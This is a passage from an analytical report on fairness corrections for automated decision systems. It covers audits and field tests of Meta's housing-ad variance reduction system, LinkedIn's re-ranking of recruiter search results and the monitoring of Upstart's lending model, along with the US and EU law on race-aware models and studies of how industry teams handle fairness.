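For each housing ad, the reviewer, Guidehouse, received the number of impressions by group in the eligible and actual audiences. It recalculated each ad's variance and the percentage of ads within each limit. In both of its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* reports (2023 and 2024), the results matched Meta's exactly. This rules out arithmetic errors but can't show that the counts were right.

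The reviewer had no records of individual users or impressions, so it tested the earlier steps on invented data. It made up 10,000 ads and 10 million users, gave each user a surname, postcode area and sex, and had Meta run the data through Meta's own process.

In the first report, this test gave the invented ads an average variance of 5.0% without the privacy noise and 6.7% with it. The noise also reduced the share of ads within the 5% limit from 54.2% to 32.9%. For one ad, 30 runs on the same data gave variances from 2.9% to 26.3%. On average, then, the noise made Meta's compliance look worse than it was. But the system also uses noisy measurements to make its corrections, so it may sometimes correct a difference that doesn't exist or overlook one that does.

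Guidehouse noted that measured variance can also fall for ads with few impressions, because Meta records a small count as zero if noise pushes it below zero. The firm considered this practice reasonable. It also found that the results were sensitive to Meta's rule for estimated race, which assigns a person to a group if the estimated probability is at least 50%. Errors in estimated race can hide a real gap, as the earlier example of the lender with only addresses showed.

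The reviewer calculated a worst case to account for known weaknesses in the 2024 data. This treated ads as failures if they had very small samples of eligible users, or if their total impressions differed noticeably between the count by sex and the count by race. Among ads with more than 1,000 impressions, the share within the 10% limit for race fell only from 85.5% to 85.3%, still above the target.

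The agreement allowed the reviewer to request any further information needed to verify the targets, and set out how to resolve disputes over these requests. The reviewer's task was limited to that verification. It ran no test ads and, according to Imana and colleagues, received no information about what the system cost advertisers.

The results also do not show what the system achieved, because they compare its delivery with a target rather than with delivery by the ordinary software. The share of ads within the 10% limit for race rose by 8.3 percentage points between early 2023 and mid-2024. Meta may have improved the system, or advertisers may have run ads that appealed more evenly to different groups. The rules for counting also changed. The 2023 reports covered only ads that started and finished within a four-month period, but from 2024 the reports covered every ad that finished in the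 period, even if it had started earlier. Nobody can separate these explanations without comparing similar ads that ran outside the system.

### A test with a comparison group

Imana and colleagues ran the same ads with and without the system. Leaving a real housing ad undeclared would have broken Meta's rules, so they used non-housing ads and declared one copy of each as housing, which switched the system on. The six ads promoted a hair product associated with Black women, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service. Each copy ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20.

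Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see their ads. The researchers therefore built their audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which include race. They took Black voters from one set of media regions and white voters from another. Meta does report the region of each impression, so they could tell the viewer's race from the region. Each audience list contained 7,500 each of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The researchers ran 36 pairs of campaigns, testing six ads on three audiences, with separate tests for race and sex.

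The eligible shares were harder to obtain because only Meta knows them. The researchers estimated them by averaging the delivered shares of all the ads that ran under the system, which gave 42% Black and 58% white, and 45% male and 55% female. This method is partly circular because ads that cluster together will be close to their own average, even if that average is wrong. However, the estimates were close to the makeup of the subset of uploaded voters that Meta could match to accounts, which was about 43% Black and 45% male.

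The difference for race was clear:

| Test | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Race, 18 pairs | Variance above 10% in all 18 | Below 10% in all 18, and below 5% in 15 |
| Sex, 18 pairs | Variance below 5% in 15 | Further reduction in some pairs |

Black users received 60 to 65% of impressions for the hair product without the system and 43 to 44% with it. Meta's system steers delivery using race estimated from surname and address, but the researchers measured the result using the race that voters had recorded. Estimation errors therefore did not prevent a large correction, at least for Black and white users in one state.

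The two copies in each pair went to different people so that they would not compete with each other. Competition from other advertisers may have differed within a pair, and the three repetitions only partly deal with this. But chance differences would sometimes have favoured the copy without the system, and for race the direction was the same all 18 times.

According to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), Meta has also applied the system to employment and credit ads since October 2023. The settlement did not require this and sets no targets for these ads. When the researchers declared the hair-product ad as employment or credit, 55 to 60% of impressions still went to Black users. The estimated eligible share was 42%, so the variance was 13 to 18%, well above the limit for housing and not much better than without the system. This part of the study tested only one ad, though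 on three audiences. The most likely explanation is that Meta set a looser limit where the settlement had not imposed one.

### Fewer people for the same money

Across all the pairs, ads under the system reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people was 12.02% higher. These figures largely reflect the same effect, because the budget was fixed. If $20 reaches 10% fewer people, the cost per person rises by about 11%.

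One would expect some loss of reach when a system moves delivery away from the people who are cheapest to reach. Suppose members of group A cost 1 cent each to reach and members of group B cost 2 cents. An advertiser who spends $16 on A and $4 on B reaches 1,600 people in A and 200 in B. If the ad has to reach equal numbers, the same $20 reaches about 667 people in each group. Total reach falls from 1,800 to about 1,333, but more than three times as many people in B see the ad, so this isn't levelling down. Whether it is a good exchange depends on how much one values equal access.

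In the real tests, the disadvantaged group often gained nothing. Imana and colleagues examined the six pairs for the hair product. In four of them, the ad reached fewer people in both groups when the system was on, which goes beyond levelling down. In a fifth, it reached far fewer people in one group without a corresponding gain in the other. The settlement permits this because it limits only each group's share of the audience and doesn't require the total to stay the same.

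As a simple alternative, the researchers then divided the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign under Meta's system. Over 36 comparisons, the divided budget reached more people in every group in the vast majority of cases, so making the audience more balanced did not have to reduce reach.

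This alternative would be difficult to use. Advertisers rarely know the race of their audience, and Meta may not offer housing advertisers targeting options that describe protected groups. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could divide the budget itself, using the race estimates it already makes. Equal budgets also don't guarantee equal impressions if one group costs more to reach. The tests covered only small campaigns aimed at Black and white users, so they don't show how well the method would work for a national advertiser or with more groups.

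Nobody tested a built-in constraint, such as training Meta's click-prediction model so that its predictions depend less on race or sex. The study compares using an overlay with using none and with spending the money differently, so it can't show whether constrained training would have reached more people.

### What a system can leave out and still comply

Every ad above the minimum size counts equally toward the targets, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. For race, the targets allow 19% of ads to exceed the 10% limit, even if those are the largest ads.

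To estimate how much leaving out large campaigns could matter, Imana and colleagues used a sample of about 33,000 political ads from 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions in total, because Meta publishes such data for political ads. The largest 19% of ads had 78.9% of the impressions, while a random 19% had about 19%. Under the 5% limit, 39% of ads may exceed it, and if those were the largest ads, they would account for 90.3% of impressions. Housing ads may be distributed differently, and the study has no evidence that Meta left large campaigns out. But the reviewer could have checked, since it received each ad's impressions and variance. The researchers recommend separate targets for small and large campaigns.

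Counting impressions instead of people can also hide a disparity. In an example from the study, an ad is shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, the variance is zero because the impressions are evenly split, yet 100 times as many men as women learn of the opportunity. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a summary of the study for lawyers and enforcement agencies, Ebadolahi (2025) argues that an even split of people reached matters far more than an even split of impressions.

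Ebadolahi adds that the system does not cover other protected characteristics, such as disability and national origin, or combinations of race and sex. An ad could therefore go mostly to Black men and white women and still meet the targets for both race and sex.

Finally, the system applies only to certain kinds of ad, which do not include ads for education or health care. A lawsuit in Washington, D.C., alleges that Meta steers ads for colleges by race. In July 2025 the court refused to dismiss the case, which allows it to proceed but does not decide whether the allegations are true. Brody, who regards the case as a model for others, formerly led the legal team that developed it.

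### After the end of court oversight

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the settlement put Meta under court oversight and regular review until June 27, 2026. Meta's duties to run the system for housing ads and report on it were limited to that period, as was the government's promise not to sue over the same allegations.

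It is unclear what has happened to the system since. On July 18, 2026, three weeks after the oversight was due to end, Austin's announcement had not been updated since December 2023 and did not mention the end of the settlement. In September 2026 ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' published rules, recorded that Meta still had special categories for housing, employment and financial ads. The rules for these categories cover what advertisers must declare and may do, so Meta could keep them and still weaken the system or switch it off.

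Public reporting had apparently slowed well before then. The agreement called for a compliance report every four months, but in December 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case still listed only five verification reports, the last from October 2024, with an update in December 2024. The page dated from January 2025, so later reports may exist.

An outsider could check whether the system still works without needing Meta's cooperation. The paired test requires only an ordinary advertising account and a list of voters, and its 72 ads had a combined budget of $1,440. Being easy to test this way is a practical advantage of an overlay that can be switched on and off from outside. To test a constraint inside a trained model, an outsider would need the unconstrained version for comparison.

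### LinkedIn's recruiter search

LinkedIn introduced an overlay voluntarily, after testing it on live users. When recruiters search LinkedIn for candidates, a model ranks the people who match. If the model tends to give men slightly higher scores, the first page may show few women even though many qualified women match the search. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe the overlay, a program that reorders the results after the model has scored them.

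The program aims to give men and women about the same share of every top section of the list as they have among all candidates who match the search. If a group's share is *p*, then the first *k* places should contain at least *p* × *k* of its members, rounded down, and at most *p* × *k*, rounded up. The program fills the list from the top:

1. If a group would otherwise fall below its minimum at the next place, the program chooses the highest-scoring remaining candidate from that group.
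2. Otherwise it chooses the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group that has not reached its maximum.

Suppose 40% of the matching candidates are women, but the five highest scores all belong to men. The first two places go to men. The first three places must include at least one woman, because 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the highest-scoring woman comes third. The fourth place goes to a man and the fifth to a woman. Within each sex, the model's order stays the same.

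LinkedIn randomly assigned recruiters to the old or the new ranking. The number of searches with representative results nearly tripled under the new ranking, and the company's business measures did not change significantly. LinkedIn then introduced the new ranking for all users of its recruiter product. Because the assignment was random, a change in the job market or in how recruiters searched would have affected both groups equally. The result is therefore good evidence that the new ranking caused the improvement, evidence that Meta's compliance reports could not provide.

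The program improved the list, but not necessarily hiring, because a recruiter can still contact mostly men from a balanced list. It also does not correct for who matches the search in the first place. If a recruiter requires 15 years without a career break, and this excludes more women than men, the program will reproduce the smaller share of women among those who remain.

### The monitor of Upstart's lending model

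Upstart is an American company whose model assesses borrowers for banks, using education and employment as well as credit history. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that a hypothetical graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would pay more for a loan through Upstart than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. Upstart then agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024.

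This was a passive monitor, but it did much more than count approvals. The lawyers and their statistical experts had access to the model and its data, and asked three things:

- whether the model used protected attributes or close proxies for them
- whether approval rates and prices differed between groups
- whether another model could serve the same purpose with smaller differences

Lenders generally may not ask for race on such loans, so the firm estimated it from names and addresses, which introduced the errors described earlier. The firm found a difference in approval rates for Black applicants large enough to justify a search for a less discriminatory alternative. A monitor that received only decisions could have found the same difference, but it could not have run the search, which requires training new models on the lender's data.

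The search produced alternatives with smaller disparities, but the two sides disagreed about whether Upstart should adopt one. According to the final report, they reached an impasse over how much predictive performance an alternative could lose and still count as a workable replacement.

Statistics alone can't resolve this kind of dispute. Suppose that borrowers chosen by the current model default 10% of the time, and those chosen by the alternative 10.1% of the time. In a test on 10,000 loans, the standard error of each rate is about 0.3 points, so the test can't reliably tell the two models apart. A monitor could reasonably say that the alternative appears to perform equally well. But if the difference is real, a lender that makes 100,000 loans will have 100 more defaults, and it could reasonably object to paying for them. More data would show whether the loss exists, but someone would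 still have to decide whether the smaller disparity is worth the extra defaults.

The effect of the monitoring itself is also unclear. There was no comparable lender without a monitor, and interest rates rose steeply in 2022, which changed who applied for loans and who could afford them. A fall in the approval gap during those years could have come from the monitor's pressure, Upstart's regular updates to its model or a different mix of applicants. The search for alternative models avoids this problem because it compares several models on the same past applicants. But no one knows whether refused applicants would have repaid, so any estimate of accuracy for a model that would have approved them is partly a guess.

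## The law: what each approach may use and must show

Most correcting overlays use each applicant's group when deciding, which helped them in the experiments but is a serious weakness in US law. An organisation with separate cut-offs by race rejects some people it would have accepted had they belonged to another race, which is plainly disparate treatment.

### Correcting scores by race

Employers face the clearest ban on adjusting test results by group. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination in employment, and Congress amended it in 1991 to stop "race-norming", the practice of grading aptitude tests by a different standard for each race. As Bent explains in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), section 703(l) forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cut-off scores or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis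 of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

Bent imagines a city that promotes firefighters using a written exam and a field test, weighted equally. The exam predicts success well for white candidates but not for others, and the field test does the reverse. The city wants the exam to count for 75% of a white candidate's score and 25% of anyone else's. A candidate with 90 points on the exam and 60 on the field test would then score 82.5 if white and 67.5 if Black. Title VII forbids this even if the new weights predict better for both groups. Courts have accepted different cut-offs for men and women in physical tests, such as 30 push-ups for men and 14 for women, but their reasoning rests on physical differences between the sexes and doesn't apply to race.

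Whether a machine-learning score counts as an "employment related test" is less certain, and Bent discusses the question in a separate part of the article. An employer would be unwise to rely on the argument that it doesn't, because Title VII's general ban on disparate treatment would apply even if section 703(l) didn't.

Section 703(l) has no equivalent for lenders, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has much the same effect. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulations under that act, states in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that directly considering a protected attribute when evaluating an application would typically be disparate treatment. The act makes an exception for special purpose credit programs, which offer credit to people who would otherwise probably not get it. The old regulation let a commercial lender require participants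 to share a characteristic such as race. The bureau narrowed that exception in 2026, which leaves even less room for group-specific cut-offs.

A fairness shield has the same legal problem as separate cut-offs because it also uses a person's group to decide. Meta's advertising system avoids this objection because it never receives the user's race. But Meta used estimated race to steer the system, so legally it is closer to a model trained under a constraint.

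### Whether training with race is different

A model trained by the reductions method gives two people with identical applications the same chance of a loan, whatever their race. But in the earlier example, the constraint raised the cut-off in the north from 50% to 56% only because more members of group A live there. A northerner with a 53% chance of repaying therefore loses the loan, whether they belong to group A or group B. The applicant's own race made no difference, but the lender chose this rule for its effect on racial groups.

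The disagreement is about which of these facts matters. Under the anticlassification view, the law protects individuals from being sorted by race, while under the antisubordination view, it exists to end practices that keep a group in a worse position. A constrained model seems acceptable under antisubordination but doubtful under anticlassification, at least if choosing a rule for its racial effect counts as sorting people by race.

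The leading case is the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, then refused to certify the results because they would favour white candidates. The Court held that this was disparate treatment. An employer may discard results for such a reason only if it has a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. But the Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

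That distinction favours a built-in constraint over a correcting overlay. The lender imposes the constraint before anyone applies, whereas the overlay changes results the model has already produced, which is closer to what New Haven did. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, therefore advises organisations to build non-discrimination in at the start, because correcting results later might be unlawful. Pauline Kim, a law professor, replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that *Ricci* has a narrower reach. New Haven's firefighters had studied for a particular exam and taken it. An employer that audits its model, finds a disparity and changes the model for future applicants takes nothing away from anyone already selected. If Kim is right, a monitor that leads to retraining is on safer legal ground than an overlay that reverses individual decisions.

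Bent treats race-aware training as a form of affirmative action, which he calls "algorithmic affirmative action" after the legal scholar Anupam Chander, and concludes that the law leaves some room for it. Kim objected to the label in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022). Affirmative action needs a special justification because it gives someone a preference, but many uses of race in building a model give no one a preference. There is no single correct model, so an applicant who would have done better under a different one has not lost anything they were entitled to. This argument is strongest when a developer uses race to find errors in the data, or to remove the influence of past discrimination, as Grabowicz and colleagues do. It is weaker for a strict limit on the approval gap, which must be met even if that means refusing people who would probably repay.

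Both sides wrote most of this before 2023, when the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. That decision didn't mention algorithms, but it made courts more likely to be suspicious of any racial purpose. No US court appears to have ruled on a model trained under a fairness constraint.

### Keeping group data away from the developers

Many US lenders avoid the question by dividing the work. The developers train the model without data on race. A separate compliance office, often directed by lawyers, estimates applicants' race from surname and address, because Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about race unless another rule requires them to, as for mortgages. The office then measures the gaps between racial groups and tests individual inputs. If it finds a large gap, it may ask the developers to drop an input or to supply other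 models of similar accuracy.

Choosing among finished models can have some of the effect of a constraint. Suppose the developers supply ten models, all trained without race, and the compliance office recommends the one with the smallest gap between racial groups. Race has influenced which model the lender uses, although no developer saw anyone's race. The lender can say that every model was race-blind and that it picked the less discriminatory alternative, as disparate-impact law encourages. That is easier to defend than a penalty on approving members of one group, even if the final models are the same.

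Regulators and plaintiffs can also use the records against the lender. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives lenders a privilege to withhold the results of some self-tests, but it covers tests that create new information, such as sending in people who pose as applicants, and generally not statistical analysis of the lender's existing files. If a monitor reports a gap every month for three years, a plaintiff may therefore be able to use those reports as evidence.

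### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a statute. Title VII has expressly allowed disparate-impact claims since 1991, and the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act allows them too, so private plaintiffs can still bring these claims under both laws.

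The agencies followed the order. According to Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Codifies Existing Disparate Impact Rules* (2025), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission no longer pursues disparate-impact theories. The Federal Trade Commission stopped pursuing them in August 2026, as Berry reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

For lenders, the largest change was to Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since 1977 the regulation had recognised an "effects test". Under this test, a practice that harmed one group more could be illegal regardless of the lender's intent, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well with less disparity. The CFPB removed the test in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. The official commentary now permits neutral criteria unless they function as proxies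 "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected characteristics.

The word "advantaging" matters for constrained training. In the north-south example, the constraint uses area as a stand-in for race to narrow a racial gap. A court could find that this applies a neutral criterion as a proxy with the intention of advantaging group B. The lender would answer that it wanted to avoid discrimination, not to favour anyone. But under the new text, a lender that uses proxies to close a gap faces at least as much legal risk as one that ignores the gap.

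The CFPB bases the change mainly on the wording of the act. In earlier cases the Supreme Court looked for language about effects, such as the Fair Housing Act's ban on practices that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The credit act has no such phrase. It forbids creditors to discriminate "on the basis of" race and the other attributes, which the bureau reads as a ban on intentional discrimination. The bureau adds that the act's exceptions, such as permission to ask about marital status for certain purposes, all allow conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment. If Congress had meant to cover disparate impact, one might expect an exception for it too.

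Opponents reply that the Supreme Court used the same phrase, "on the basis of", in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case that established disparate impact in employment. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that Congress modelled the credit act on *Griggs*. A 1976 Senate report supports this argument by telling courts they could consider the effects of a creditor's practices and naming *Griggs* as a guide. In 1995 and 1997 Congress also declined to pass bills that would have limited the act to intentional discrimination.

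The opponents also rely on *Inclusive Communities*. In that case the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act that covers real-estate transactions, including home loans, and also lacks effects language. The bureau answers that a nearby exemption for appraisers would be pointless unless that section covered disparate impact, and that the credit act has nothing similar. This distinction is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on an exemption that Congress added years later. The history favors the opponents, but the bureau's reading fits the present Court's habit of putting text before history, and the lawyers at Consumer Finance Monitor think the Court may well adopt it.

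The policy arguments bear more directly on algorithms. The bureau fears that, to avoid liability, lenders will consider race when setting policies or give up useful innovations. It also sees a conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection to the extent that disparate-impact liability forces lenders to balance outcomes by race. Opponents answer that the bureau gave no examples of lenders doing this, and that automated models make the effects test more necessary because a model can reproduce past discrimination without anyone intending it. Under the new regulation, for example, the north-south lender's gap breaks no rule unless someone chose the area to keep group B out.

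No court has settled the matter. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026, but did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. The court has scheduled written arguments until January 12, 2027. In October 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations brought a second case in Massachusetts (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). If a court strikes down the rule, lenders that followed it in good faith have a defence under the credit act for what they did before the ruling, but that defence does not cover claims under the Fair Housing Act or state law.

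### State laws that still look at results

New Jersey moved in the opposite direction in December 2025, when its Division on Civil Rights adopted detailed rules on disparate impact under the state's Law Against Discrimination. The rules cover employment, housing, home lending and other fields. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD With Broad Reach* (2025), tools such as CV-screening algorithms get the same analysis as decisions by people. The New Jersey Administrative Code's *Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2026) defines automated employment decision tools to include software meant to aid human decisions as well as software that replaces them. A correcting overlay used in hiring would therefore probably be such a tool itself.

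An employer cannot satisfy these rules by monitoring alone. Under the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Guidance on Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025), an organisation is liable for any unlawful discrimination that results from its use of a tool, so liability depends on the results and not on how carefully the organisation watched them. Mondaq's *New Jersey Takes the Lead on AI Accountability in the Workplace* sets out the steps in an employment case:

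1. The complainant shows that a practice has a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is necessary for a substantial, legitimate and non-discriminatory interest.
3. The complainant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve that interest.

In home lending, the burden at the last step apparently falls on the business. In September 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block the rules. Romero reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (2026) that the association claims a lender must prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. A monitor that counts decisions can't produce that proof, but a lender that trained its model at several tolerances and recorded each version's accuracy and gap would have at least part of it.

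The association also claims that a challenger may rely on national or census figures instead of the lender's own applicants, and need not show that the gap is statistically meaningful. If so, a lender gains little from a monitor whose interval still includes zero. The association's main objection is that the safest way to comply is to make race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. One possible answer is that a lender can replace one race-blind model with another without classifying any applicant by race, but it is unsettled whether choosing a model for its racial effect is itself disparate treatment. No judge had ruled when Romero wrote.

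California may follow with stronger enforcement against discrimination in lending and housing. *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reports that the state's legislators passed a bill in 2026 that would allow this.

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest of these laws to accepting measurement alone. Before using an automated tool for hiring or promotion, an employer must have had an independent auditor compare selection rates by sex and race within the past year, and must publish a summary. The law sets no maximum gap between the rates and doesn't require the employer to correct one. The employer's own monitor wouldn't be enough, because the auditor must be independent. A published gap could also lead to a claim under another law.

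### What an outcome monitor is for now

Under the old Regulation B, an approval gap was the first step towards liability, so a lender whose monitor detected one knew it might have to justify a practice or look for an alternative. Under federal law, a gap no longer has that consequence for credit other than home loans. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* describes this as the end of banks' legal duty to test their algorithms for accidental bias. Strictly, the old rule made lenders liable for unjustified effects rather than requiring them to test, but most of the pressure to test came from that liability. BLDS and SolasAI, two firms that do such testing, joined the Washington lawsuit and say in the complaint that they have already lost work.

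Monitoring still has three legal uses. It helps a lender prepare for disparate-impact claims, which are still possible if the lender makes home loans or operates in a state such as New Jersey. It is also useful to a lender that expects the rule to be overturned. And it can help detect disparate treatment, though for this it must measure something other than the overall approval gap. Suppose loan officers may override the model, and they approve 10% of the applicants it rejects in group A but only 4% of those with the same scores in group B. The overall gap might be small, but the unequal use of overrides is evidence that the officers treat the groups differently.

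Intent is harder to monitor because decisions don't show the reasons behind them. Evidence of whether a lender uses the area to predict repayment or to keep out group B is in emails, design documents and staff members' memories. Knowing about a gap is also not the same as intending it. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that discriminatory purpose means acting because of the effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. Keeping the area in the model after a warning doesn't by itself prove an unlawful purpose, though a plaintiff will cite the warning as evidence.

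Some lenders that supported the new rule asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep testing with estimated race. The bureau declined, saying that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it has no authority over other laws. It had also criticised disparate-impact liability for compelling lenders to run these analyses. Testing appears to remain lawful, but the federal government no longer gives lenders much reason to do it or any assurance about how they may use the results.

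### What bank supervisors expect

Banks also receive guidance on managing models of every kind. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve issued it in April with the two other main federal bank supervisors, and it is meant chiefly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance recommends validation as well as monitoring. A bank should generally validate a model before first using it, which includes examining its design, assumptions and data. If the bank urgently needs the model sooner, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely until validation is complete. Monitoring continues while the model is in use, and a model that no longer performs as expected "may warrant overlays, adjustment, or redevelopment". (In banking, an overlay is any adjustment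 on top of a model's output, usually for financial reasons.) The same principles apply to a vendor's model, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

A correcting overlay may need its own validation. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories, and excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that are not based on such theories. A fairness shield would probably count as a model. Under the guidance, banks should also consider how models interact, which matters when an overlay is added to a model that already has a constraint.

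The guidance is not binding. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they may still act if the bank manages a model poorly and this leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a model can be sound by this standard and still discriminate. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, such as a language model that reads loan applications, and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for those systems.

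### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 relies much more on duties that apply before anyone has suffered harm. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants as high-risk. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it, and some on the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds its own model is both. The table covers the duties most relevant to discrimination:

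| Duty | What the Act requires | What a monitor contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | The provider reduces risks through design as far as technically feasible, then controls those that remain. It tests the system before release against measures chosen beforehand. | Control of the remaining risks |
| Data (Article 10) | The provider examines training, validation and test data for likely biases, and takes measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. | Nothing before release, but later evidence of biases that the provider missed |
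| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | The system's design lets people understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The deployer appoints competent people to do this. | Information for those people |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | The provider collects and analyses data on performance throughout the system's life. | Most of what is needed on discrimination |
| Monitoring in use (Article 26) | The deployer watches the system's operation and informs the provider of risks. | Most of what is needed on discrimination |

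Monitoring alone would therefore not satisfy the Act, mainly because of Article 9. A provider that could have reduced a risk of discrimination through design is not allowed to leave it in place and rely on monitoring to detect it. The Act doesn't require a built-in constraint, since it sets no limit on the approval gap and names no method. Better data, different inputs or a correction that is part of the system's design might be enough. But Article 9 puts design before control, and that order is the closest that any of these laws comes to a rule on whether an overlay can replace a constraint.

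A monitor such as FairMon also doesn't provide human oversight by itself. Someone has to receive the alarm, understand it and have the authority to act. A person who reviews one application at a time can override individual decisions but can't see a gap in approval rates between groups, so effective oversight of discrimination probably needs both the monitor and the person.

EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. Article 10 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, pass the data to no one else, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.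 These conditions suit a test before release or a constraint in training better than an overlay that needs every applicant's ethnicity indefinitely. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to deployers, so a lender that wants to run its own monitor should check the Act as amended.

The permission covers only the use of data. Separate cut-offs by ethnic origin would still normally be direct discrimination under EU equality law, much as they would be disparate treatment in the United States. The Act treats a lender that adds a correcting overlay to a vendor's model as the provider, with all the duties in the table, if the vendor's original assessment did not foresee the change and the change affects whether the system complies.

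An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for lenders and employers, and to August 2, 2028 for makers of regulated products that contain AI, such as medical devices. EU equality law already forbids indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact, so a lender whose model produces an unjustified ethnic disparity can be liable before either date.

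## How organisations choose at the start of an implementation

Ideally, an organisation would settle these technical and legal questions before it built or bought a model. Studies of practice suggest that many instead find a gap after release and then use whatever remedy the finished system still allows.

### What teams do in practice

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic study of commercial teams. It drew on interviews with 35 people at 10 large companies and a survey of 267 practitioners. Of those surveyed, 51% said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams often discovered serious fairness problems only after release. One engineer's method was to release the model and see whether "someone raises hell online". Only 21% of survey respondents belonged to teams that had tried to fix a fairness problem.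 Of these respondents, 73% had collected more training data, and 54% would have found help comparing remedies very useful.

Several of the interviewed teams preferred small local fixes, such as blocking particular outputs, because changes to the data or the model could have side effects. These fixes were crude correcting overlays, and some harmed other users. The researchers had sought out teams whose products had attracted bad press, so their interviewees were probably more concerned about fairness than most.

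More recent interviews give little sign that teams now decide earlier. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners and did not mention fairness when recruiting them. When fairness competed with performance, usability or deadlines, 16 left it out of the decision, six treated it as negotiable and four put it first. Eleven used no technique to promote fairness, and only three measured it with explicit metrics. Ten said that their organisations had no official record of fairness requirements. One participant explained that the project had no such requirement, "so there wasn't a trade off", and the team therefore never considered a constraint. The sample is too small to estimate rates for the industry, but its participants worked on several continents and at every level of seniority.

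At large platforms, legal and fairness teams get involved at different times. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports 2022 interviews with 11 engineers who built recommender systems at seven companies. The legal team joined when the engineers requested data, and told them which inputs they could not use. The fairness team usually joined only after the model had gone into testing with real users. These companies therefore dealt with forbidden inputs at the start and left much of the work on unequal results until after release. By then, most engineers could choose whether to act on the fairness team's advice. One said the team would normally remove a single input on request, but anything requiring a lot of work needed a broader discussion. All 11 spent at most a tenth of their time on fairness.

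*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, a 2026 study of recruitment in two organisations, found that participants could accept that a hazard existed and still reject the proposed remedy. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), practitioners described their companies' fairness frameworks as fragmented and unevenly applied, and said they had to justify fairness work against deadlines and budgets.

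Employers that buy software have less to choose from. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) reviewed research and regulation in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*. They argue that employers are legally responsible for hiring tools they cannot inspect, while vendors cannot see how the tools perform with each employer's applicants. They cite a finding that only 5% of employers had posted the bias audits that New York City's Local Law 144 requires. (Some of the others may have concluded that the law did not cover their tools.)

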